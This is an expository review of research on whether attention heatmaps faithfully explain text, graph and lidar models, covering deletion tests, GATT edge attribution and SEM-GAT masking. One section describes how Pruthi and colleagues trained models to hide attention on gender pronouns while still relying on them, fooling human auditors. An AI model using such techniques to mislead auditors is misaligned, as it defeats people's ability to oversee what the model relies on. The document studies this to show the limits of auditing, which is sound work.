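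In the third test, they imposed the BiLSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word separately, and compared the results with those from letting this network learn its own weights. If the BiLSTM's attention identifies useful words, it should help the simpler network too. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, in which they trained whole classifiers to imitate the original model's outputs with different attention. All figures in the table are F1 scores.

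| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't establish that the BiLSTM relied on those words in the way the heatmap suggests. The imitating model's weights may do badly for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. They apply to hidden states, which can hold information from elsewhere in the text, while the simple network has only the word at each position. A weight on "was" could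 be reasonable if the hidden state there contains information about "waste", but it doesn't help a network that receives only "was".

To train the imitating classifiers, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' outputs, KL measures how far the new attention $\alpha_a$ is from the original attention $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. On the full reviews, one such classifier reached an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original, with outputs that differed by 0.014 on average and a divergence of 0.405 in its attention. A larger $\lambda$ raised the divergence to 0.615 with almost no loss in F1. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.409 cost nothing, but at 0.646 the F1 score had dropped to 0.690.

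Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted much of "Attention is not Explanation", including its correlation results, which they found convincing. They also confirmed that whole models can make similar predictions with quite different attention, though they showed that searching for alternative attention weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates how different the attention can be. But the fact that another heatmap was possible doesn't mean that the original explains nothing. Whether the alternatives matter depends on the purpose of the explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of what a model did.

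### Training a model to hide what it uses

The imitating classifiers had no particular word to hide. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from words that an auditor would object to, such as "he" and "Ms." in a system that sorts biographies into surgeons and other physicians. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

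$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

$I$ is the set of forbidden words. The penalty is about $0.01\lambda$ when those words receive 1 per cent of the attention, and $4.6\lambda$ when they receive 99 per cent. The formula does not discourage the model from using the words, as long as their weights are low. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of attention on the forbidden words in brackets.

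| Model and task | Forbidden words removed | Ordinary training | With penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.4 (0.08) |
| BiLSTM, gender of the subject | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (under 0.000001) |
| No encoder, gender of the subject | 66.8 | 100 (99.2) | 99.4 (3.4) |
| BiLSTM, film review with an unrelated sentence added | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7) | 60.6 (0.04) |

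In the gender task, the labels came from the pronouns, so a model can't reach 100 per cent without using them. The penalised BiLSTM used them while giving them almost no attention. The film-review task was harder to fake because the whole review was forbidden, and the BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy, although BERT, a larger Transformer model, kept more than 90 per cent.

Pruthi and colleagues also worked out how the models still used the gender information in the pronouns. When they set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the gender information into the states of other words. The model without an encoder has no such connections, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer. The heatmap shows only the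 weights, but a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

They then showed heatmaps from the surgeon task to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With the penalised model, which was about as accurate, they judged that gender had influenced none. The students rated the misleading heatmaps 2.67 for trustworthiness on a four-point scale, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Heatmaps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitating models scored only 1.00, because those models usually put all the attention on one uninformative word.

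Three students are a small sample, and the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces misleading attention of this kind. But it means that low attention on a sensitive input is not evidence that the model ignores that input, especially when the company supplying the heatmap has a reason to want the attention to be low.

### How many words have to go

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier standard, testing only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the last layer, regardless of which words the information came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They used product, restaurant and film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten possible classes.

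Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. This gives some support to attention as an explanation. However, in models that weight whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

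A further test removed attention weights, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changed. If the highest weights in the heatmap explain the decision, removing a few of them should change it. In recurrent models that weight individual words, the class often stayed the same until the weights for a large part of the text had been removed. This result excludes texts whose class never changed, so it understates the problem.

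Removing states in order of gradient usually changed the predicted class sooner than removing them in order of attention. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking. This comparison somewhat favours gradients, because Serrano and Smith used the gradient of the predicted class's probability. That ranking first removes the states that support the decision, whereas attention may also rank highly some states that count against it, and removing those makes the decision firmer.

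The encoder made a large difference. Replacing the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side made the class change after far fewer removals. With no encoder, the class changed even sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. But multiplying the attention weight by the gradient often did better than using either alone, which fits the three-node example, where the contribution was weight times value.

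### Support or suppression

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the most highlighted input counts against the prediction. Their test computes fidelity+ for only the input with the largest explanation weight, using the model's confidence in its original answer. If the weight is positive, removing the input should lower confidence. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has the wrong sign, which they call a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: cutting it out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank. The table gives the share of violations over nine datasets of text and images.

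| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

On Transformers, attention was barely better than random at this test. It still did better than random at finding inputs that matter. Removing the most attended inputs lowered confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random ones. A heatmap can therefore be partly right about which inputs matter but show almost nothing about the direction of their effect. Liu and colleagues found that the usual deletion scores don't detect this problem. In a Transformer that answers questions about pictures, examples with violations scored about as well as those without.

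The most relevant results for scene graphs come from models that answer questions about pictures. Several of these models detect the objects in a picture and then weight the object regions, much as the lane-change system detects cars and then scores them. In two such models, the most attended region failed the test about 40 per cent of the time.

The test counts only the sign of an input's effect, so a violation doesn't always mean strong suppression. An input with almost no effect will fail about half the time. A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this happens often. On one set of picture questions, attention had a violation rate of 40 per cent. Multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient, without its sign, reduced the rate to 25 per cent, even though every weight was still positive. Some of the original violations must therefore have come from highlighting regions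 with little influence. Including the sign reduced the rate to 6 per cent.

### The dispute since then

Some later results seem more favourable to attention but are based on a different measure. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, measured the mutual information between hidden states and the output, or how much knowing a state reveals about the output. In a BiLSTM with the same kind of attention that Jain and Wallace had used, states with higher weights tended to contain more of this information. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the hidden state at one word can carry information about the output that came from other words. Wen and colleagues also pooled the top-ranked states from many texts, so their result describes the average heatmap better than any single one.

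*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than from models that generate text. Kadem and Zheng review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) and conclude that attention gives a partial but useful signal when researchers test it by intervening in the model. They recommend using heatmaps to form hypotheses and interventions to check them. Some applied work already follows this pattern. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention is one explanation among several, then deletes the most attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the prediction changes.

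A more ambitious approach learns how much weight to give each attention head. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes random parts of the input from a set of training examples, measures the effect on the text that a language model generates, and fits a coefficient for each head to predict this effect from the head's attention. On new examples, the weighted attention is about as reliable as running the deletions again and takes a fraction of the computation. Averaging the heads without these weights can be quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to image regions, using 1,152 attention values per region, one for each head in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Both methods take their evidence from deletions and use attention to predict the deletions' effects with less computation.

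Even the claim that attention is merely a plausible explanation needs evidence that people find the heatmaps useful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts sorting research papers consistently found the model's predicted probability helpful, but generally not the highlighted words. The study was small and covered only one field.

### What carries over to graphs

The results on recurrent text models apply most directly to attention over time. The temporal attention in the lane-change system has nearly the same design as the attention in Jain and Wallace's classifiers, except that its LSTM reads only forwards. We should therefore expect that removing the most attended frame will often leave the label unchanged. Giving the LSTM states equal weights would be an easy first test, but Yu and colleagues did not report doing this.

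For nodes, the outcome depends on how far message passing has spread the information. If a sentence were a graph with each word joined to the next, two rounds of message passing would reach two words in either direction, the same range as the encoder for which Serrano and Smith found attention more informative. A traffic scene is more tightly connected, and two rounds are enough to link all the cars in a lane. The network may therefore behave more like the recurrent classifiers. Attention on input nodes that have not yet exchanged information should behave more like attention in the models without an encoder.

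Alternative weights should be harder to find in these models than in text classifiers. A scene graph may have ten nodes instead of 179 words, so there are fewer ways to distribute the weights. The number of possible outputs also matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had much more effect on the questions about CNN articles, where the model chooses among many answers, than on the two-class tasks. A brain-scan model that distinguishes seven tasks is therefore probably harder to manipulate than one that separates safe clips from risky ones.

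The sign problem doesn't depend on recurrence, and the results on object regions suggest that it will be common. An engineer could also, in principle, hide the lane node by applying Pruthi and colleagues' penalty to it, and message passing would still deliver its information to the cars.

The text experiments provide little evidence about attention on edges, because most of them changed only the attention just before the last layer. A graph attention network applies attention in every layer, so changing a weight in the first layer also changes the weights in the second. A raw edge weight from one layer is therefore only part of a longer route through the layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) reports that attention matched planted explanations surprisingly well once the calculation followed those routes.

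## Tracing attention through the layers of a graph network

In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues describe GATT, a calculation that follows these routes. For a prediction about one node, GATT combines the attention weights from all layers into one score per edge. The usual alternative is to average each edge's weights over the layers and heads.

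Attention maps have mostly served as a baseline for other explanation methods, and the comparison was not always fair. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an edge-masking method of the same name and used it and a gradient method to explain one network, but took the attention weights from a separate graph attention network trained on the same data. If those weights missed the right edges, attention may have been a poor explanation, or the second network may have worked differently from the first.

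### The computation tree

Shin and colleagues use the example of a two-layer graph attention network with one head that predicts the label of node 27 in an artificial graph. Node 27 has three neighbours, nodes 6, 40 and 75. Every node also attends to itself, so the last layer computes node 27's final vector from four vectors, its own and those of its neighbours. The first layer computes each of those four vectors in the same way. The computation tree is a diagram of this process, with node 27 at the root and the starting vectors as the leaves.

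The edge from node 40 to node 27 occurs twice in the tree. In the last layer, it passes node 40's vector directly to node 27. In the first layer, it contributes to node 27's intermediate vector, which the last layer carries forward through node 27's link to itself. The edge from node 70 to node 40 occurs once, in the first layer, because node 70 is two steps from the target.

The network also computes a last-layer weight for the edge from 70 to 40, but this weight affects only the final vector of node 40, so it does not affect the prediction for node 27. Averaging still includes this weight, and it ignores how much of a first-layer message the last layer passes on.

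GATT finds every place where an edge occurs in the tree, multiplies its weight there by the weights on the rest of the route to the root, and adds up the results. In the example, the edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the first. Node 27's link to itself has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer, so only a quarter of the first-layer message reaches the root. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

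Now suppose that the edge from 70 to 40 has a weight of 0.6 in both layers. Its average is 0.6, slightly above the 0.575 for the edge from 40 to 27. But its GATT score is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, because node 40 passes its vector on with a weight of only 0.25. The averaged map would therefore show the more distant edge as brighter, although its GATT score is less than a third of the other edge's.

For a network with $L$ layers, the score of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ in the prediction for node $v$ is

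$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} [C_L(L-m)]_{v,j}\,[A(m)]_{j,i}, \qquad C_L(k) = A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(L-k+1)$$

$[A(m)]_{j,i}$ is the weight of the edge in layer $m$. The matrix $C_L(L-m)$ is the product of the weight matrices of all later layers, so its entry for $v$ and $j$ is the combined weight of all routes from $j$ to $v$. The last layer has no later layers, so $C_L(0)$ is the identity matrix.

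Since the weights into each node add up to one, the terms from each layer also add up to one over all edges, including the links from nodes to themselves. The last layer's share goes entirely to links that end at the target, so in a two-layer network these links receive at least half of the total score, whatever the network has learned. Shin and colleagues want nearby edges to score higher because they tend to occur more often in the tree. But this also means that part of every GATT map reflects the shape of the graph, and the map would be brightest around the target even if the network weighted all neighbours equally.

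### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for Transformers in 2020, multiplies attention matrices, as El and colleagues do for their combined heatmaps. Rollout estimates how much information from each input word reaches each position in the last layer, and it accounts for the connections that carry a word's vector past an attention layer unchanged.

In a graph, rollout would score the nodes where routes start, whereas GATT scores the edges along the routes. Adding up GATT's first-layer terms for all the edges that leave a node, including its edge to itself, gives that node's rollout score, except that rollout also allows for vectors that pass through a layer unchanged.

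Shin and colleagues argue that graph networks need their own method because a Transformer usually lets every position attend to every other, while a graph network uses only the edges that exist. The matrix formula also works on a fully connected graph, so this difference matters less than it may seem. GATT mainly adds a way to assign credit to edges.

Both methods leave out the vectors that the weights multiply, so a high score doesn't show whether a route raises or lowers the output. The heatmap of the lane and the two cars has the same weakness.

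### The test on seven datasets

Shin and colleagues tested GATT's faithfulness on four networks of research papers linked by citations (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Arxiv) and three sets of linked university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). The models predicted the class of each paper or page. For 100 target nodes per dataset, they weakened one edge at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. They then correlated this fall with the edge's score.

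They ran the test on the standard graph attention network (GAT) and on a revised version, GATv2. The table gives the correlations for two-layer networks with one head. Random scores had correlations close to zero.

| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, layer average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
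| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

On GAT, GATT's improvement over averaging is large and consistent. A correlation of 0.85 means the scores account for about 72 per cent of the variance in the effects, compared with 3 per cent for a correlation of 0.18. On GATv2, GATT still does better than averaging, but on Cora its scores account for only about 1 per cent of the variance.

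Some of the high correlations depend on a few edges with large effects. When Shin and colleagues compared only the order of the edges, the correlation for GATT on the two-layer GAT was 0.83 on Citeseer but 0.26 on Arxiv. A GATT map of the Arxiv network may therefore identify the strongest edges correctly but rank the rest poorly.

They also tested two simplified versions of GATT on GAT. One adds up an edge's weights wherever the edge occurs in the tree, without multiplying them by the later weights. The other keeps that multiplication but averages over the routes instead of summing.

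| Dataset | Layers | GATT | Without multiplication | Mean instead of sum | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora | 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer | 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer | 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed | 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

The version without multiplication helps to explain why averaging does so badly. In a two-layer network, it differs from the layer average only by leaving out the last-layer weights of edges that don't end at the target, and by a factor of two that doesn't affect the correlation. On Cora, leaving out these weights is enough to raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.77. Multiplication matters more with three layers, where the routes are longer.

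However, leaving out those weights also makes the edges around the target brighter relative to the others, and weakening a nearby edge probably has a larger effect in most networks. Running the GATT formula with equal weights on all neighbours would show how much of the correlation comes from distance alone, but Shin and colleagues compared GATT only with the simplified versions, averaging and random scores. The low correlations on GATv2 still suggest that favouring nearby edges is not enough to produce a high correlation.

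This test also included no gradient methods or GNNExplainer, so it doesn't show whether GATT is more faithful than they are.

### GAT and GATv2

Shin and colleagues attribute the drop on GATv2 to a difference that Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, had found between the two designs. In GAT, we can split the learned vector $a$ into two halves, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and write the attention score of node $j$ for node $i$, before the softmax, as

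$$e = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a_1^{T} W h_i + a_2^{T} W h_j\right)$$

The first term is the same for all the neighbours of $i$, so it can't change their order. LeakyReLU and the softmax don't change the order either, because a larger input always gives a larger output. The ranking therefore depends only on $a_2^T W h_j$, which is computed from the neighbour alone. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. The receiving node $i$ can affect how much the weights differ but not how its neighbours rank.

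For example, a car and a cyclist in a traffic scene may both have edges from a traffic light and a parked van. The light might matter more for the car and the van more for the cyclist, but a single GAT head must rank the light and the van in the same order for both. A node with a high score gets the highest weight wherever it appears, so a map of one head in one layer is close to a map of node scores drawn on the edges. Different heads can rank the nodes differently, but each head's ranking is static.

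GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before multiplying by $a$, which lets the ranking depend on both nodes:

$$e = a^{T}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

Brody and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a lookup task, in which each node in one row has to find the node with the matching letter in another row and copy its number. A GAT with one head couldn't fit even the training data. A GAT with eight heads could, but it performed poorly on new graphs. A GATv2 with one head solved the task perfectly with up to 100 letters.

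According to Shin and colleagues, static attention makes the weights more predictable, which strengthens the link between GATT and the output. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because GATT uses the weights that the network computed for the given graph, and it isn't obvious why their effect on the output should be easier to predict when every node ranks its neighbours in the same order.

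### Setting a score to zero

How Shin and colleagues weakened the edges may also have contributed to the drop. Removing an edge would give the network an unfamiliar graph, so they kept the edge and set its pre-softmax attention score ($e$ in the formulas above) to zero.

Zero is not a low value for this score, because the softmax uses exponentials and the exponential of zero is one. If an edge's score is negative, setting it to zero raises the edge's weight. The softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, so two networks can compute identical weights from different scores. Take a node with three incoming edges:

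| Edge | Weight in both networks | Score, first network | Weight after zeroing | Score, second network | Weight after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1 | 0.47 | −1 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | −2 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.04 | −2 | 0.21 | −4 | 0.67 |

In the first network, zeroing weakens edge A, leaves edge B unchanged and strengthens edge C. In the second, it strengthens all three, and the edge with the lowest weight changes most. The two networks make the same prediction and have the same GATT map, but the test would give different results for them.

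This problem should be milder for GAT, which applies LeakyReLU last. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, often to a fifth of their size, so a score of −4 would become −0.8. GATv2 multiplies by $a$ last, so its scores can be strongly negative. The low correlations on GATv2 could therefore partly result from the test itself.

Results for SuperGAT, another design, suggest that this is not the whole explanation. One version of SuperGAT multiplies the GAT score by a number between zero and one, so its negative scores are no further below zero than GAT's. In this version, the ranking of neighbours can depend on the receiving node. On Cora, Shin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 for GATT on its two-layer network, much closer to GATv2 than to GAT. This result fits their explanation better than the problem with zeroing. Repeating the test with a very low score instead of zero would help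 to distinguish the two explanations, because a very low score would reliably weaken the edge.

The test is also less independent than a deletion test on the input, because it changes the same attention scores that determine GATT. A change to a first-layer weight affects the target through the later weights that GATT multiplies, so some correlation is built in. The correlation could still have been low, because the effect also depends on the vectors, which GATT ignores. A high correlation shows that GATT predicts what happens when the attention changes, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an object or a relation disappears from the scene.

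Shin and colleagues put more emphasis on whether GATT identifies the edges whose weakening changes the predicted class. On GATv2, the AUC for this was 0.96 on Cora, compared with 0.62 for averaging, and 0.997 on Pubmed, compared with 0.94. But random scores, which should be near 0.5, got 0.13 on Pubmed. If ten edges had changed the class, 0.13 would be about four standard deviations below 0.5. There were probably only a few such edges, so the 0.997 is not strong evidence. The Cora result doesn't have this warning sign, since random scores got 0.49 there.

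### Recovering planted answers

Shin and colleagues also checked GATT on two artificial tasks with a known correct explanation. BA-Shapes, which comes from *GNNExplainer*, attaches 80 "houses" of five nodes each to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the original graph, and the correct explanation is the edges of the house. In the Infection task, some nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network predicts how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path between them. The table gives the AUC for three-layer networks.

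| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Layer average | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.879 | 0.472 |
| Gradient | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.500 |

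GATT is the only method in the table that does well in all four columns. It also needed only about half a second to calculate the scores for 400 nodes of BA-Shapes, while GNNExplainer took 250 seconds.

A map with a high AUC can still rank many wrong edges above the correct ones. Suppose 100 edges surround a node and two of them are correct. At an AUC of 0.863, about 13 wrong edges rank above each correct one on average. At 0.998, the average is about 0.2.

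The other methods rank in a completely different order on the two tasks. FastDnX, which explains a simple substitute for the network, is the best on BA-Shapes and close to random on Infection with GATv2. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) also found that four established methods, including integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, recovered differently organised signals from planted patterns in a network of proteins. A good result on one planted task therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a method will do on another.

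Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) designed the Infection task in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* because they considered the older tasks unreliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. A network that has to tell graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B may learn to detect only B and answer "A" by default. A faithful explanation would then never contain pattern A. If half of a pattern is enough for the right answer, a faithful explanation may leave out the other half. A badly trained network may not use the pattern at all, as the triangle counters in Knyazev and colleagues' study showed.

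The most important objection for GATT is that a trivial explanation can match the planted answer. One such explanation highlights whatever is closest to the target. Another uses personalised PageRank, which runs a random walk that keeps returning to the target and scores nodes by how often it visits them. These methods don't use the trained network, so they can't explain it.

BA-Shapes seems to have this problem. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on artificial tasks of this kind, while gradient methods did better on more complex graphs. *Distill n' Explain* (2023), which introduced FastDnX, reports that a simple baseline computed from the graph's edges alone would have ranked first among the explanations of a standard graph network.

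If all neighbours had equal weights, GATT would describe a random walk from the target, much like personalised PageRank. Its score of 0.96 on BA-Shapes may therefore depend little on what the attention has learned. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT gives higher scores to the edges nearest the target, even within a house, and connected this to the problem Faber and colleagues described.

The 0.998 result on Infection is much better evidence. The graph's shape doesn't reveal which neighbour leads towards an infected node, so a method has to use what the network does with the infection status. The task also suits static attention, because an infected neighbour should rank first for every node.

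The GATv2 result is harder to interpret. This network predicted 99.9 per cent of the test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7 per cent for GAT, but GATT recovered the path less well, with an AUC of 0.863. One possible reason is that the task requires more evidence than the planted path. To conclude that the nearest infected node is two steps away, the network also has to rule out infection among the direct neighbours. If GATv2 gives those edges more attention, a faithful map would highlight them and score a lower AUC.

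Faber and colleagues created two newer tasks, one of which tests negative evidence, meaning inputs that count against an answer. That task would be a harder test for GATT because GATT's scores are never negative. Even these tasks may not rule out simple solutions, since *Distill n' Explain* reports that FastDnX reached an accuracy of 99.5 per cent on the negative-evidence task and 94.0 per cent on the other.

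### Are attention networks "highly explainable"?

Shin and colleagues have strong evidence for the standard GAT with one head, when the question is which edges affected the prediction for a single node. For such a network, following the routes gives a better edge map than averaging the layers. But their conclusion that graph attention networks are "highly explainable" if researchers process the weights correctly is too broad. For GATv2 and SuperGAT, GATT improves on averaging but predicts little of the change in confidence. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the attention design is likely to affect the results, and leave a systematic comparison to later work.

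Adding heads also lowers GATT's correlation in deeper networks. In three-layer GATs, it fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed when the number of heads rose from one to eight. Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GATT, and they suggest that the networks may learn to ignore some heads, whose weights the average still includes. Differences between heads seem not to explain the drop, since in a further test on networks with four heads, it hardly mattered which head they used in each layer.

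Many predictions made from scene graphs, such as whether a lane change is risky, concern the whole graph. To explain predictions about whole graphs, Shin and colleagues computed a GATT map for every node and added the maps together, as the network's readout does with the node vectors. They tested whether the combined scores identified the edges that could change the predicted class. On the MUTAG molecules, the AUC was 0.87 for GATT and 0.47 for averaging. On graphs of contacts between people in a hospital, where the network had to distinguish doctors from nurses, the AUC was 0.60 for GATT, 0.57 for averaging and 0.49 for random scores.

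## Removing objects from a robot's map

In two studies, University of Oxford researchers removed every object of one type, such as all the poles in a street or all the chairs in an office, from graphs of a robot's surroundings and measured how much this affected the robot's ability to work out its position. Yu and colleagues did not test their driving map by removing objects.

### Aligning two laser scans

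The first study tested SEM-GAT, a network that Panagiotaki, De Martini and colleagues (2023) built to estimate how far a car has moved and turned between two lidar scans. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In SEM-GAT's graph, each point is a node with a class, such as "pole" or "building", and nearby points on the same object are connected by edges. After two rounds of message passing, a point's vector describes the shape around it.

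The network then looks for points in the two scans that show the same spot. The candidates for a match must belong to the same class and lie within 2 metres of each other. Graph attention gives each candidate match a weight, and the network keeps only the strongest match for each point in the second scan. The weights $w_{ij}$ enter the alignment directly:

$$H = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(p_i - \bar p)(q_j - \bar q)^T$$

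Here $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the positions of two matched points, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the average positions in each scan. A standard matrix decomposition of $H$ gives the rotation between the scans, and the shift follows from the rotation and the two averages.

In SEM-GAT, the weights multiply measured positions, so a match with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum. In most of the earlier cases, the weights multiplied learned vectors that could contain information from elsewhere in the graph. SEM-GAT's weights also have a defined meaning, because Panagiotaki and colleagues trained them to be high for true matches and low for false ones. The validation error was 0.084 with this training and 0.5 for the same design without it.

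A match with a high weight can still have little influence, because the size of each term in $H$ also grows with the distance of both points from the centre of their scans. On a heatmap, a pole 5 metres from the centre with a weight of 0.6 would look much brighter than a fence post 40 metres away with a weight of 0.1. But the pole contributes 0.6 × 5 × 5 = 15, while the fence post contributes 0.1 × 40 × 40 = 160.

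The effect of a match also depends on whether it agrees with the others. If every match were exact, almost any set of positive weights would give the same, correct rotation. The weights matter because some matches are wrong, and the network has to give them low weights. Some of the most useful attention weights may therefore be the low ones, which appear as dark areas in the heatmap.

### The most attended classes

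Panagiotaki and colleagues averaged the weights by class on eleven recorded drives from the KITTI dataset. Sidewalks had the highest average (0.49), followed by fences and poles (both 0.44). Buildings averaged 0.32, traffic signs 0.13 and people 0.08. On each of the ten drives through towns and countryside, poles or sidewalks ranked highest.

They first concluded that the network prioritises poles and sidewalks in every environment, including highways. But on the one highway drive, poles averaged 0.06 and sidewalks 0.00, and fences had the highest average. A follow-up study, *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze, 2023), attributes this to the highway having no poles or sidewalks to attend to.

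They also suggest that buildings score low because their points are so dense that the network has trouble picking out the important ones. The softmax may contribute to this, because it divides a fixed total weight among a point's candidates, and a thin pole provides fewer candidates than a wall. The ranking may therefore partly reflect point density, though this can't be the whole explanation, since sidewalks are large surfaces too.

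### Masking one class at a time

The follow-up study tested whether the most attended classes matter for the alignment. On each drive, Panagiotaki and colleagues masked each of the top three classes separately, then the top three together, the top five together and three random classes. They also masked all the corner points and all the surface points. They masked nodes both by removing them from the input graph and by setting the attention weights to zero in the last layer.

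For each mask, they took two measurements. The first was the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after masking, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second was the change in pose error, calculated by adding the average change in rotation error, in degrees, to the average change in translation error, in metres.

The divergence describes the attention and not the model's response. In an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations*, the same researchers explain that they freeze the weights for this step. If the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to one, the result depends only on $s$, the share of all the attention that the masked class held:

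$$\text{JSD}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[s + (1-s)\log_2\frac{2(1-s)}{2-s} + \log_2\frac{2}{2-s}\right]$$

A class with 5 per cent of the attention gives a divergence of 0.16, and one with 50 per cent gives 0.56. A class's share depends on both the number of its matches and their average weight. For example, 50 pole matches with an average weight of 0.55 add up to 27.5, while 1,000 building matches with an average of 0.40 add up to 400. A class can therefore lead the ranking and still have a small divergence.

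Panagiotaki and colleagues report a "strong linear correlation" between the divergence and the change in pose error when they masked single classes, and conclude that this proves attention weights are valid indicators of importance. The workshop paper made a weaker claim, describing the two measurements as "almost proportional" for most masks and calling for further experiments.

The paper focuses on masking single classes because larger masks also remove many points, which would disturb the alignment regardless of how much attention those points received. With the top five classes masked, SEM-GAT could not produce a usable estimate on six of the eleven drives. The paper considers the number of points in a single class negligible, but this is more plausible for poles than for sidewalks or vegetation.

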